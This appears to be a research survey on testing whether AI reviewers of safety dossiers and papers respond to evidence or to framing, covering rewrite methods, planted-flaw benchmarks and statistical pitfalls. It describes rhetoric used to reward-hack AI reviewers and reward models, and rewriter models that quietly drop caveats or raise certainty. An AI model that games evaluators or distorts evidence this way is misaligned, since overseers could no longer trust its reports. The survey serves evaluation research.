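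Another experiment avoids some of these problems by using a dictionary and simple rules to insert hedges into the confident papers, with no other changes to the text. All three reviewers in this test rated the hedged versions lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the version without the extra hedges for 39% of the papers and the version with them for 6%. No model rewrote the text at this step, so facts lost in rewriting cannot explain the lower ratings.

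However, inserting boosters into the hedged papers also lowered the ratings from all three reviewers. Words that a program inserts by rule may make the prose clumsy or inconsistent, and a hedge can still weaken a claim. The experiments show that heavy hedging lowers these models' ratings, but some of the reduction may have been justified.

A safety dossier can keep the evidence fixed by stating the exact result in both versions. The plain dossier could read "We think the system may meet the limit. It missed one of 6,000 emergencies." The persuasive one could read "The system clearly meets the limit. It missed one of 6,000 emergencies." A reviewer of either version can then work out from the same figures how much confidence the test supports.

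### Rewriting twice

Rewriting also introduces unrequested changes that can affect the verdict. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that a single automatic rewrite raised AI reviewers' ratings of 60 papers by an average of 0.45 points. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, rewriting sometimes lowered ratings. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the original papers an average of 5.29, the confident versions 4.74 and the hedged versions 4.52. Comparing only the originals with the hedged versions would suggest that hedging lowered the rating by 0.77 points, but the confident versions also scored 0.55 points below the originals.

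One solution is to rewrite the same original in two opposite directions and compare the results. Any side effect that the two rewrites share then cancels out. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did this, and *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method with weaker checks on content.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related method for documents that already have one style or the other. It was designed for *reward models*, which score chatbot replies and help to train chatbots, but it can be applied to any reviewer that gives a score. A rewriter changes the document to the other style and then back again. The experimenter compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original.

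Let *y* be the original dossier, *y*′ the first rewrite, *y*″ the second, and *R* the reviewer's score. The effect of persuasive framing on one dossier is

*d* = *R*(*y*′) − *R*(*y*″) if the original is plain, and

*d* = *R*(*y*″) − *R*(*y*′) if the original is persuasive.

Both lines subtract the score of a plain rewrite from the score of a persuasive one. The estimate is the average of *d* over all dossiers. If *R* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, it estimates the *framing gap*, which is the approval rate with persuasive framing minus the rate with plain framing, with the evidence held fixed.

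In an invented example, a reviewer scores two triage dossiers from 0 to 10, and both originals contain typos. Persuasive language adds 0.5 points to a score. The rewriter also fixes the typos in any dossier it handles, which adds 1.5 points.

| Original | Score of original | Score of first rewrite | Score of second rewrite | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
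| Plain | 5.0 | 7.0 (persuasive) | 6.5 (plain) | 7.0 − 5.0 = 2.0 | 7.0 − 6.5 = 0.5 |
| Persuasive | 5.5 | 6.5 (plain) | 7.0 (persuasive) | 5.5 − 6.5 = −1.0 | 7.0 − 6.5 = 0.5 |

Persuasive language appears to help a lot in one case and to hurt in the other when the experimenter uses only one rewrite. Using two rewrites gives the right answer in both cases.

To test the method against a roughly known answer, Reber and colleagues asked whether beginning a movie review with a vowel changes the score a reward model gives it. This should make almost no difference. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest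 that the vowel lowered the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the team added more typos, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also used paired prompts to study biases in models that judge replies, including one that makes a reply more agreeable to the user and one that removes the agreeable language.

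The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on which way it is changing the style, and that they affect the score by the same amount in either style. The second assumption is unlikely to hold exactly for yes-or-no verdicts, because a side effect such as fixing typos cannot help a dossier that the reviewer would approve anyway. The first is a bigger problem in safety dossiers, because a rewriter may drop caveats when it tries to be persuasive.

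Suppose the triage dossier mentions that all the test patients were adults, and the rewriter deletes this caveat whenever it makes a text persuasive. If the original is plain, the first rewrite loses the caveat, and the second can't restore it because the rewriter works only from the first. The comparison between the two rewrites is fair because both lack the caveat, although their content differs from the original dossier's. If the original is persuasive, the first rewrite is plain and keeps the caveat, while the second is persuasive and loses it. The estimate then includes the benefit of hiding a limitation. If the rewriter also invents a reassuring claim whenever it makes a text persuasive, and removes it when it makes the text plain, the estimate is wrong whichever style the original has.

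Side effects can also build up with each rewrite. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Across the team's rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. On sentences from radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. (GPT-5.4-mini compared the texts, and people who made the same comparisons often disagreed with one another, so the exact percentages are uncertain.)

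If a second rewrite raises the score slightly more, double rewriting makes the effect of persuasion look too small when the original is plain and too large when it is persuasive. With equal numbers of each, the two errors cancel if they are the same size. Experimenters should therefore start from both kinds of dossier and report the results separately. A large difference between the two results could be real, since Reber and colleagues point out that adding a quality and removing it can have different effects. It could also mean that the rewriter is changing the evidence.

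### Checking the rewritten dossier

One way to check a pair is to ask another model whether the two versions have the same meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how well this works by changing one qualifier in each of 80 short passages, for example from "some" to "all" or from "roughly" to "exactly". Four models judged whether each new passage preserved the meaning well enough to count as a change of style only. Gemma 4 31B then reworded everything except the sentence with the new qualifier, and the four models answered the same question again.

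DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only the qualifier changed, and 60 of 77 when the surrounding text also changed. Rewording the surrounding text raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points across the four models. In one case, DeepSeek identified the change from "often" to "always" but described it as minor and approved the passage.

Kaliutau reduced wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points by telling the models to check every claim, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and cause, and to reject a passage if any of these had changed. With these instructions, DeepSeek approved only 1 of 78 passages, although Gemma still approved 19 of 80. He did not test the instructions on full rewrites that preserved the meaning, so the models may also reject many good pairs. If the surviving pairs were mostly those with the mildest changes in tone, the experiment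 would underestimate the effect of framing.

A review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20, even though the prompt required Gemma to keep every fact and qualification. Gemma is a much weaker model than Claude Opus 5, so this rate may not apply to the rewritten conference papers. Still, it is a good reason to check rewrites even when the prompt has rules against changing the meaning.

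For a safety dossier, the experimenter can list every claim that bears on safety before the rewriting starts, then check that each one appears in both versions. A program can compare the numbers, but a person should read the passages where the wording of a claim has changed. Including a few pairs with deliberate errors, as Kaliutau did, helps show how many errors the checker misses. The experimenter should repair or discard faulty pairs before seeing any verdicts, so that the verdicts cannot influence which pairs are kept.

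| Check | What to compare | Example of a failed edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | Every figure, what it counts, and words such as "about" or "at least" | "Missed one of 6,000 emergencies" becomes "missed almost no emergencies" |
| Scope | The patients, hospitals and uses that each result covers | "Adult patients" becomes "patients" |
| Strength of claims | Differences such as "may" and "does", "should" and "is", "some" and "all" | "A nurse should reread every note" becomes "a nurse rereads every note" |
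| Caveats | Every condition and limitation | "If future cases resemble these" disappears |
| Named gaps | Every missing test or unanswered question | "We have not tested the system on children" becomes "we look forward to helping children too" |
| New claims | Any statement about safety that appears in only one version | "The system" becomes "the independently validated system" |
| Surface cues | Whether the intended cue changed and the others stayed the same | The more confident version is also twice as long |

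## How can the evidence be changed while the framing stays fixed?

A model may give the same verdict to the plain and persuasive versions of a weak dossier simply because it approves everything. To check whether the evidence affects its verdicts, an experimenter needs to weaken the support for a claim while keeping the tone, length and layout the same. This test measures the *evidence gap*, the approval rate with strong evidence minus the approval rate with weak evidence, with the framing held fixed. A model that approves every dossier has an evidence gap of zero.

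### Ways to weaken a dossier

| Edit | Strong dossier | Weakened dossier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller sample | "No missed emergencies in 6,000 emergency cases" | "No missed emergencies in 300 emergency cases" |
| Missing test | One paragraph reports a test on children. | A paragraph of the same length describes the children's ward. |
| Result that no longer supports the conclusion | "It caught all 40 heart attacks, so it recognizes them reliably." | "It caught 29 of 40 heart attacks, so it recognizes them reliably." |
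| Correlation restated as cause | "Waiting times fell after the trial began." | "Waiting times fell because the trial began." |
| Removed condition | "The system meets the limit if a nurse rereads the non-urgent notes." | "The system meets the limit." |

Cutting the sample, removing a test or worsening a result gives the hospital less reason to approve. Restating a correlation as a cause changes only the team's claim, not the test results. A reviewer judging the argument should object, but the claim is about waiting times, which have no bearing on the 0.1% limit for missed emergencies, so the verdict on deployment should not change. If the team removes a condition from its conclusion, the right verdict depends on what the rest of the dossier says. If the test report still mentions that a nurse reread the notes, a careful reviewer can see that the conclusion has become too broad. If the experimenter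 deletes every mention of the nurse, no reviewer could know that the result depended on one, and approving the dossier isn't a mistake. The experimenter therefore has to decide which verdict each version deserves before collecting reviewers' verdicts.

The weakened dossier must also be internally consistent. If the summary reports 300 cases and the appendix still reports 6,000, a model may reject the dossier because of the contradiction, without considering whether 300 cases are enough. If the dossier also says "our large test", which is fair for 6,000 cases but exaggerated for 300, changing the number makes the framing more boastful as well as the evidence weaker. It is easier to first write prose that suits both versions and then fill in the number.

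### The rule of three

In the earlier version of the triage example, only the team with the smaller test could truthfully write "no missed emergencies". Now suppose the system missed none in either test, so both teams can write it. The same words then support very different conclusions because the tests differ in size.

Let *p* be the system's true miss rate. If the cases are independent, the chance of getting through *n* emergencies without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher miss rate, a clean result would be even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

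*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is the *rule of three*. Drug-safety specialists use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

| Emergencies tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Meets the 0.1% limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
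| 6,000 | 0.05% | Yes |
| 3,500 | 0.09% | Yes |
| 2,500 | 0.12% | No |
| 300 | 1% | No |

The table also shows how large the edit must be to change the verdict. A clean test needs about 3,000 cases to meet the limit, so cutting the sample from 6,000 to 3,500 weakens the evidence but should not change the verdict. It would be wrong to count approval of both versions against a model. The number of cases needed depends on the confidence level. At 99% the bound is about 4.6/*n*, so 3,500 cases are no longer enough, although 6,000 still are. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that lets the analyst choose the level, so the prompt should state which level the hospital uses.

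The rule depends on several assumptions, and each of them is another place to weaken a dossier without touching its headline:

- The team would have noticed every miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers of a "no events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. If the triage team would have noticed only 40% of misses, the bound for 6,000 cases rises from 0.05% to 0.125%, and the system fails.
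- Future patients resemble the test patients. The rule also applies to subgroups, so if only 300 of the 6,000 emergencies were children, the bound for children is 1%.
- The cases are independent. A few hundred patients who each came in many times tell the hospital less than 6,000 different people.
- The team reported every test it ran. A system that misses one emergency in 200 gets through a single test of 300 cases about 22% of the time, but if the team runs ten such tests, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them comes out clean.

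A model that approves the 300-case dossier may not have used the number, or it may be unable to work out what the number implies. Asking it for the upper bound in a separate prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

### A test on 133 research papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, ran the reverse test on AI systems that write peer reviews. They treat a research paper as a graph with four layers, in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions together support the findings the paper presents as its contribution. A finding is sound only if every conclusion beneath it is sound and together they are enough to establish it. A safety case has much the same structure, with its top claim in place of the finding.

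Dycke and Gurevych damaged only the upper three layers because a reader can check the links above the method using the paper alone, while judging the method takes outside knowledge.

| Layer | Damage | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Turns a correlation into a cause, reverses a cause, or drops a condition | A method that beat certain earlier systems now "outperforms all existing models". |
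| Conclusion | Adds an invented result that the experiments don't support | A 5% gain in accuracy acquires "an even greater improvement of 7%". |
| Result | Weakens or negates a result | A consistency score falls from 0.907 to 0.807. |

GPT-4o-mini extracted the graph from 133 papers accepted at major AI conferences, then wrote 391 damaged versions, each with one kind of damage. Phi-4, a smaller model, wrote 540 neutral versions by switching sentences between active and passive voice, exchanging American and British spelling, adding small language errors, or rearranging the layout. The neutral edits changed somewhat more text on average than the damaging ones, so the amount of editing could not explain a stronger reaction to the damaged papers.

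Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 edited versions. They judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, 91% were plausible and 79% were minimal, meaning they changed nothing else. They often disagreed about whether an edit to the text did any damage, with an agreement score of 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One disputed kind of edit inserted the word "significant", which may or may not be a statistical claim.

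Twelve AI systems then reviewed every version. Most were general models with a review prompt, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. One was a team of cooperating agents, and two were models trained on real peer reviews. Dycke and Gurevych took three measurements from each review: how many aspects of the paper's research logic it discussed, what share of its statements were positive, and its overall score. For each edited version, they calculated *d*, the change in a measurement from the review of the original paper.

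They compared the two kinds of edit with a mixed-effects model, which in simplified form is

*d* = *a* + *b* × *damaged* + *u* + *e*.

Here *damaged* is 1 for a damaged version and 0 for a neutral one. The term *u* is specific to each paper, because versions of the same paper are likely to get similar reactions, and *e* is the remaining noise. The quantity of interest is *b*, the extra change in the review when an edit damages the reasoning. A good reviewer should discuss the logic more, say fewer positive things and lower the score.

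None of the twelve systems showed a significant difference on any of the three measurements after correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, two of the 36 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, which is about what chance would produce. If the versions are treated as independent, the experiment would usually have detected an average shift of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it could have missed smaller differences.

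### Why the test needs neutral edits and an oracle

The neutral versions were essential because the reviewers' comments changed a great deal even when nothing of substance in the paper had changed. Dycke and Gurevych compared the points in each system's review of an original paper with those in its review of a neutral version. Of all the points that appeared in either review, only 27% to 57% appeared in both, depending on the system. Someone who compared only the reviews of the original and damaged papers would have seen large changes and might have attributed them to the damage.

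A neutral edit works best as a control when it resembles the edit that weakens the evidence. Switching to British spelling is a poor control for a change of sample size, because a model might react to any altered number. A better control for the triage dossier is to change 6,000 cases to 5,000. The upper bound is then 0.06%, and the right verdict stays the same.

Dycke and Gurevych used an oracle to check that their measurements could detect a reaction to bad reasoning. If every reviewer appears indifferent, the measurements may be too insensitive. The oracle was an artificial reviewer built to be certain to react. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, and for damaged versions it also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The statistical test detected this reaction on all three measurements.

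To rank the systems, they used the ratio

*z* = |mean change after damage − mean change after neutral edits| / standard deviation of changes after neutral edits,

averaged over the three measurements. The oracle scored 1.702. The best real system, a reviewer called Reviewer2 that its developers had built on Llama 2, scored 0.126, and the worst scored 0.018.

The oracle shows that the method can detect a clear reaction, but its ratio of 1.702 is not a realistic target. Because the oracle always starts from the same review, its reviews of the original and neutral versions shared 96% of their points, which raises the ratio by making its denominator small. A real reviewer that found every flaw but otherwise varied as much as these systems did would get a lower ratio.

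There are other reasons to be careful with this result. The reviewer models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the flaws, was a small model even then. The originals were accepted papers, but some must already have had flaws, which narrows the difference between the versions. Dycke and Gurevych also discarded appendices and cut off papers that were too long for a model, so some reviewers may never have seen the edited passage. A modest overclaim in a long paper may also deserve only a slightly lower score. A deployment decision with a numerical limit gives a clearer test, because crossing the limit should change the verdict from yes to no.

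### How well do newer models find planted flaws?

*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested newer systems on 115 of these papers by a simpler criterion, whether the review lists the flaw among the paper's weaknesses. Three set-ups built on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model listed 15% to 21% of the flaws. The team's own system, a much smaller model trained to log claims and check them as it reads, listed 27%.

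Frontier models do better on other collections. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. With a single prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60% of the errors in a 24-paper subset, including 67% of the false claims and 67% of the experimental errors, such as reversed causes and misread results. A system that took GPT-5.5 through each paper one passage at a time, with a running summary, raised the total to 72% and the share of experimental errors to 85%. (In a check of 40 planted errors, the team judged 33 to be valid.)

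How many errors a model finds in a paper depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. The table shows the percentage of errors each model found.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
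| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

A reviewer that complained about every sentence would find every planted error, so Zubeldia and colleagues also had the systems review clean copies. For most systems, under 10% of the objections to clean copies were clearly false, but with the long prompt, the rates for the three models in the table were 11.5% to 22.7% on the machine-learning papers. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms directly. In a deployment test, the strong dossier serves the same purpose as the clean copy, because a model that rejects both the strong and the weak dossier hasn't told them apart.

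Older models do far worse, and asking for an ordinary review seems to lower their performance further. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in conference papers, including strengthened claims and reversed conclusions, and kept the contradicting evidence elsewhere in each paper, where a reader could find it. Two older open models found 12% of the errors in an ordinary review and 22% when the prompt told them to cross-check. Their scores barely tracked the papers' quality. Without the figures, both models gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 to groups of papers that human reviewers had rated from 3.4 to 6.8. A deployment-approval prompt usually asks for an overall decision, which is closer to the ordinary review.

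Human reviewers also miss planted flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

### Judging whether a test is good enough

Many of these planted errors are contradictions, wrong numbers or misquoted sources, and Zubeldia and colleagues explicitly exclude missing controls and inadequate experiments. By contrast, every sentence in the 300-case triage dossier is true, and the reviewer has to notice that the test is too small to support the claim.

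The closest recent test of that judgment is *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,858 pairs of experiment plans of about 1,050 words each. One plan comes from a published machine-learning paper, and the other is the same plan with a flaw added that stops the experiment from supporting its claim. In about a fifth of the pairs, the flawed plan changes a second factor along with the one under study, so the experiment can't show which caused the result. The median edit alters only 2% of the text.

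When Claude Opus 5 saw both plans and had to pick the sounder one, it chose correctly in both orders of presentation for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would score 25%. But a deployment reviewer sees only one dossier. In a second experiment on 1,000 of the pairs, the models rated each plan separately from 0 to 100. Opus 5 did best, but rated the original above the flawed version only 68.8% of the time, where guessing would score 50%.

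That figure needs adjusting in both directions before anyone applies it to deployment. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models found easy, so the score would be higher on a random selection. They also estimate from a human check that 86% of the pairs are valid, so a perfect judge that guessed on the rest would score about 93%. But the score only requires a model to rate the original higher, which is a much weaker requirement than reaching a different verdict. A model that rates the original 82 and the flawed plan 80 counts as correct, and with a pass mark of 70 it would approve both.

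The models' explanations suggest that they often noticed the flaw and still chose the flawed plan. In many of the errors that Ebadian and colleagues read, the model named the problem, then dismissed it as standard practice or accepted the flawed plan's own justification. Sometimes it preferred the flawed plan for being more specific. In one case, a model noticed that a plan leaked some of the answers into its training data, but favored that plan because it disclosed the leak, while the other plan left its procedure unspecified. A count of the flaws that reviewers mention can therefore overstate how much those flaws affect their decisions.

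It also shows how an edit to the evidence can accidentally change the framing. The flawed plan in that case was also more detailed, so the detail may partly explain the model's preference. Replacing "6,000" with "300" avoids this problem because the sentence remains just as specific.

### Can a model notice a missing test?

Deleted evidence appears to be harder for models to detect than altered evidence. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by removing it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the authors' statements that they had registered the study in advance and reported every measure they took. Without those statements, the authors could have run many analyses and published only the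 ones that worked, and no system flagged this.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured the difference more directly in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using pairs of medical notes. One note in each pair was clean, and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. The models also saw the transcript of the consultation, so they could in principle check every fact. Across eight set-ups, the models scored the flawed note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in 50% to 63% when a fact had been removed, where chance would give 50%. Outside medicine, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the same pattern in a 72-billion-parameter model, which caught 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had added to an answer key but restored 37.5% of the correct ones they had deleted. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which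 physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be particular to models.

A deployment reviewer has no transcript to compare the dossier with, which should make a missing test even harder to notice. It also makes the edit harder to build. In the medical notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models confirmed only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. An experimenter who deletes the children's test from the triage dossier also has to check the summary, tables and conclusion for mentions of it.

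The reviewer also needs a reason to expect the test. If nothing in the prompt or the dossier mentions children, a model may reasonably assume that the hospital treats only adults. The experimenter can prevent this by stating in the prompt for both versions that the hospital treats children and requires separate results for them. The model should then reject a dossier without those results or request more testing, however complete the rest looks.

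## How far do confident wording, emphasis, length and formatting move verdicts?

A model that overlooks weak evidence may not be swayed by good presentation, so researchers need to measure the effect of framing separately. Most who have done so used conference papers, medical abstracts or chatbot replies. Framing changed anywhere from almost none to most of a model's verdicts, depending on the surface cue and on what the model had to decide.

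### Emphasis and stance

Li and colleagues tested the widest range of cues. They took 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and removed the authors' names. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in twelve ways, changing one of six features of the writing in a favorable or unfavorable direction. Five models then reviewed each version separately, once under a standard prompt and once under a strict one. Including some follow-up tests, this produced 42,396 reviews. The reviewers could give only the scores 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and a 6 or higher meant the paper was good enough to accept.

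The table shows the average change from the score of the original paper, across all reviewers, rewriters and prompts.

| Feature | Favorable version | Change | Unfavorable version | Change | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Emphasizes the reported results | +0.29 | Plays them down | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty | Claims more assertively | +0.19 | Claims more cautiously | −0.35 | 0.54 |
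| Scope | Describes the findings broadly | +0.14 | Ties them to the settings tested | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | Lists them up front | +0.19 | Works them into the text | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical style | Formal | +0.14 | Plain | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and sentences | Sophisticated | +0.02 | Simple | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Emphasizing the evidence instead of playing it down raised the share of scores of 6 or higher by 13 percentage points, compared with 12 points for novelty and 9 for scope. Sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues similarly found that reviewers rated native and non-native English almost equally.

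For novelty and scope, cautious wording lowered scores about twice as much as bold wording raised them. A team that ties its claims closely to what it tested may therefore lose more than a boastful team gains. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to heavily hedged papers.

The rewriters were told to keep the methods, values and findings, but the automatic checks covered only things like citations, equations, labels and code, so a changed claim in the body of a paper could have gone undetected. The instructions for emphasizing evidence also asked the rewriter to make clear which methods, datasets and conditions each result compared. A higher score may be justified if a reviewer can now understand a table that was unclear before. The 0.59 points therefore partly reflect clearer reporting as well as persuasion.

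The reviewers also gave separate marks for soundness, contribution and presentation. When a rewrite changed a paper's overall score, the contribution and soundness marks usually followed that change more closely than the presentation mark did. Across the combinations of reviewer, rewriter and prompt, the correlation with the change in overall score was between 0.17 and 0.84 for contribution and between 0.02 and 0.24 for presentation. Asking a deployment reviewer to grade clarity separately is therefore unlikely to keep the writing from affecting its safety grade.

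The score gap between papers rewritten to emphasize their evidence and those rewritten to play it down varied a good deal by reviewer, averaging about 0.79 points for GPT-5 mini and 0.37 for the stronger GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 scored most rewrites lower than the originals, whatever their direction. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting with the standard prompt, Sonnet's scores fell by 0.31 points for papers that emphasized their evidence and 0.44 for those that played it down. Comparing only the emphasized versions with the originals would have made it look as if Sonnet penalized emphasis.

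The choice of rewriter also mattered. Under the standard prompt, emphasizing the evidence raised scores by 0.32 points when Opus 4.8 did it and by 0.08 when GPT-5.5 did. In a follow-up, each rewriter made all six favorable changes at once, then repeated this twice on its own output. Under the strict prompt, three rounds by Opus raised the share of scores of 6 or higher from 31.5% to 48.4%, while three rounds by GPT-5.5 raised it to only 34.6%. These figures include any side effects of rewriting. Still, a developer could try several rewriters and submit the most successful version, so an average over rewriters understates the possible gain.

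Under the strict prompt, reviewers had to start from a score of 3, raise it only for concrete evidence, and not "reward polished writing, confident framing, or strong claims" unless the paper's content supported them. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to framing. The gap for evidence grew from 0.46 points under the standard prompt to 0.72 under the strict one, although the direction of change varied between reviewers and features. A hospital that told its reviewer to be tougher would probably see fewer approvals and could easily mistake that for better judgment.

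### Why low scores rose and high scores fell

Li and colleagues also grouped the papers by the score each reviewer had given the original. Under the standard prompt, emphasizing the evidence raised scores by an average of 1.05 points when the original had scored 1 or 3, and lowered them by 0.19 when it had scored 8 or 10. These averages do not by themselves show that persuasive writing helps weak papers and harms strong ones.

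Much of this pattern may be *regression to the mean*. A model's score for a paper is partly luck, and a paper with a very low score has probably had bad luck. A second review will therefore tend to give it a higher score, even if the text hasn't changed.

Suppose a reviewer gives a certain kind of paper a 5 half the time and an 8 half the time, for an average of 6.5. In a second review, papers that first got a 5 will gain 1.5 points on average, and papers that first got an 8 will lose 1.5. Now suppose favorable framing adds 0.3 points and unfavorable framing subtracts 0.3.

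| First score | Average change, favorable version | Average change, unfavorable version | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | +1.8 | +1.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | −1.2 | −1.8 | 0.6 |

Persuasion works equally well on both groups, but the favorable versions alone would show a large gain in one and a large loss in the other. The gap between the two versions is correct in both rows because luck in the first review affects both versions equally. The ends of the scale add to the pattern, since a score of 1 can't fall and a score of 10 can't rise.

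Human ratings offer a partial check. Because they are a separate measure, sorting papers by them does not pick out those the model scored high or low by chance. When the rewriters made all six favorable changes at once, scores rose by an average of 1.42 points for the papers with the lowest model scores and fell by 0.88 for those with the highest. When papers were sorted by human rating instead, the same rewrites raised scores by an average of 0.28 points in the lowest group, 0.23 in the next and 0.10 in the third. The top group had too few papers to count. If persuasion worked far better on weak papers, the trend across the human-rating groups should have been clearer, although human and model scores agree only moderately.

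Li and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern. In a separate check, GPT-5 mini reviewed the same files three times, and averaging the three reviews changed the estimated effects by a mean of only 0.04 points. This suggests that random variation in scores largely averages out over 120 papers, but regression to the mean can still affect a group chosen for its low scores.

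The same mistake is easy to make in a deployment test. If an experimenter takes dossiers that a model has rejected, rewrites them persuasively and resubmits them, the model will approve some only because it is judging them a second time. Resubmitting the original versions too would show how many approvals to expect without the rewriting.

### Favorable interpretations of weak results

In medicine, *spin* means reporting a trial in a way that makes the treatment look better than the results justify. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin influences language models. They used abstracts from 30 cancer trials, all of which overstated the treatment's benefit, although none of the trials had found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. For an earlier study of human readers, medical researchers had rewritten each abstract without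 the spin, kept it within 25 words of its original length, and replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A".

Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than the 0.71 points it had added to the ratings of clinicians and cancer researchers in the earlier study.

Recognizing spin did not protect the models from it. When Yun and colleagues asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly 97% of the time. Yet even the models that were right more than 80% of the time reacted more strongly to spin than the experts did. (Some prompts reduced the effect.)

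Spin also carried over into the models' summaries. All 22 models wrote plain-language summaries of both versions, and three models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. When the summary came from an abstract with spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the treatment 2.5 points higher, GPT-4o mini 3.6 points higher, and OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, 4.3 points higher. If one model condenses a long safety dossier before another reviews it, the summary may well keep the developer's favorable interpretation.

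However, the two versions of an abstract do not contain quite the same evidence. One trial compared two treatments in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. Its main result was a hazard ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14), so treatment A might slow the disease by about a quarter or speed it up by 14%. In the version with spin, A was "as effective as" the other treatment, and in the rewritten version it was "not more effective". The result proves neither that A is better nor that the treatments are equal.

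The two versions also include different secondary results. The one with spin gives the share of patients who benefited (42.2% against 36.1%, a difference that could be chance) and the median length of response (19.0 months against 10.8). The other omits these and reports that the treatments did not differ significantly in how long they kept working, and that slightly more patients died on treatment A. A careful reader who saw only the version with spin could reasonably think better of the treatment than one who saw only the other. The experiment therefore measures the effects of wording and selective reporting together.

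The comparison with experts is more informative because the experts read the same pairs as the models. But models may use more of a ten-point scale than people do, which would make their reactions look larger. The models are also old now, and some, such as Llama 2, were already dated at the time. Newer models may be harder to mislead, but these results can't be used to estimate by how much.

### Length and formatting

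Padding and layout are easier to test than spin because they can be changed without altering what a document says about its results. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five models pairs of answers to the same question and asked which was better or whether they tied. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. In other pairs, the answers had the same content, but one used markdown (simple codes for headings, bold text and bullet points) and the other was plain prose. The correct verdict for both kinds of pair was a tie.

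Each score below is the share of pairs in which a model chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one. A model with no preference scores 0, and one that always chooses the longer or formatted answer scores 1.

| Model | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
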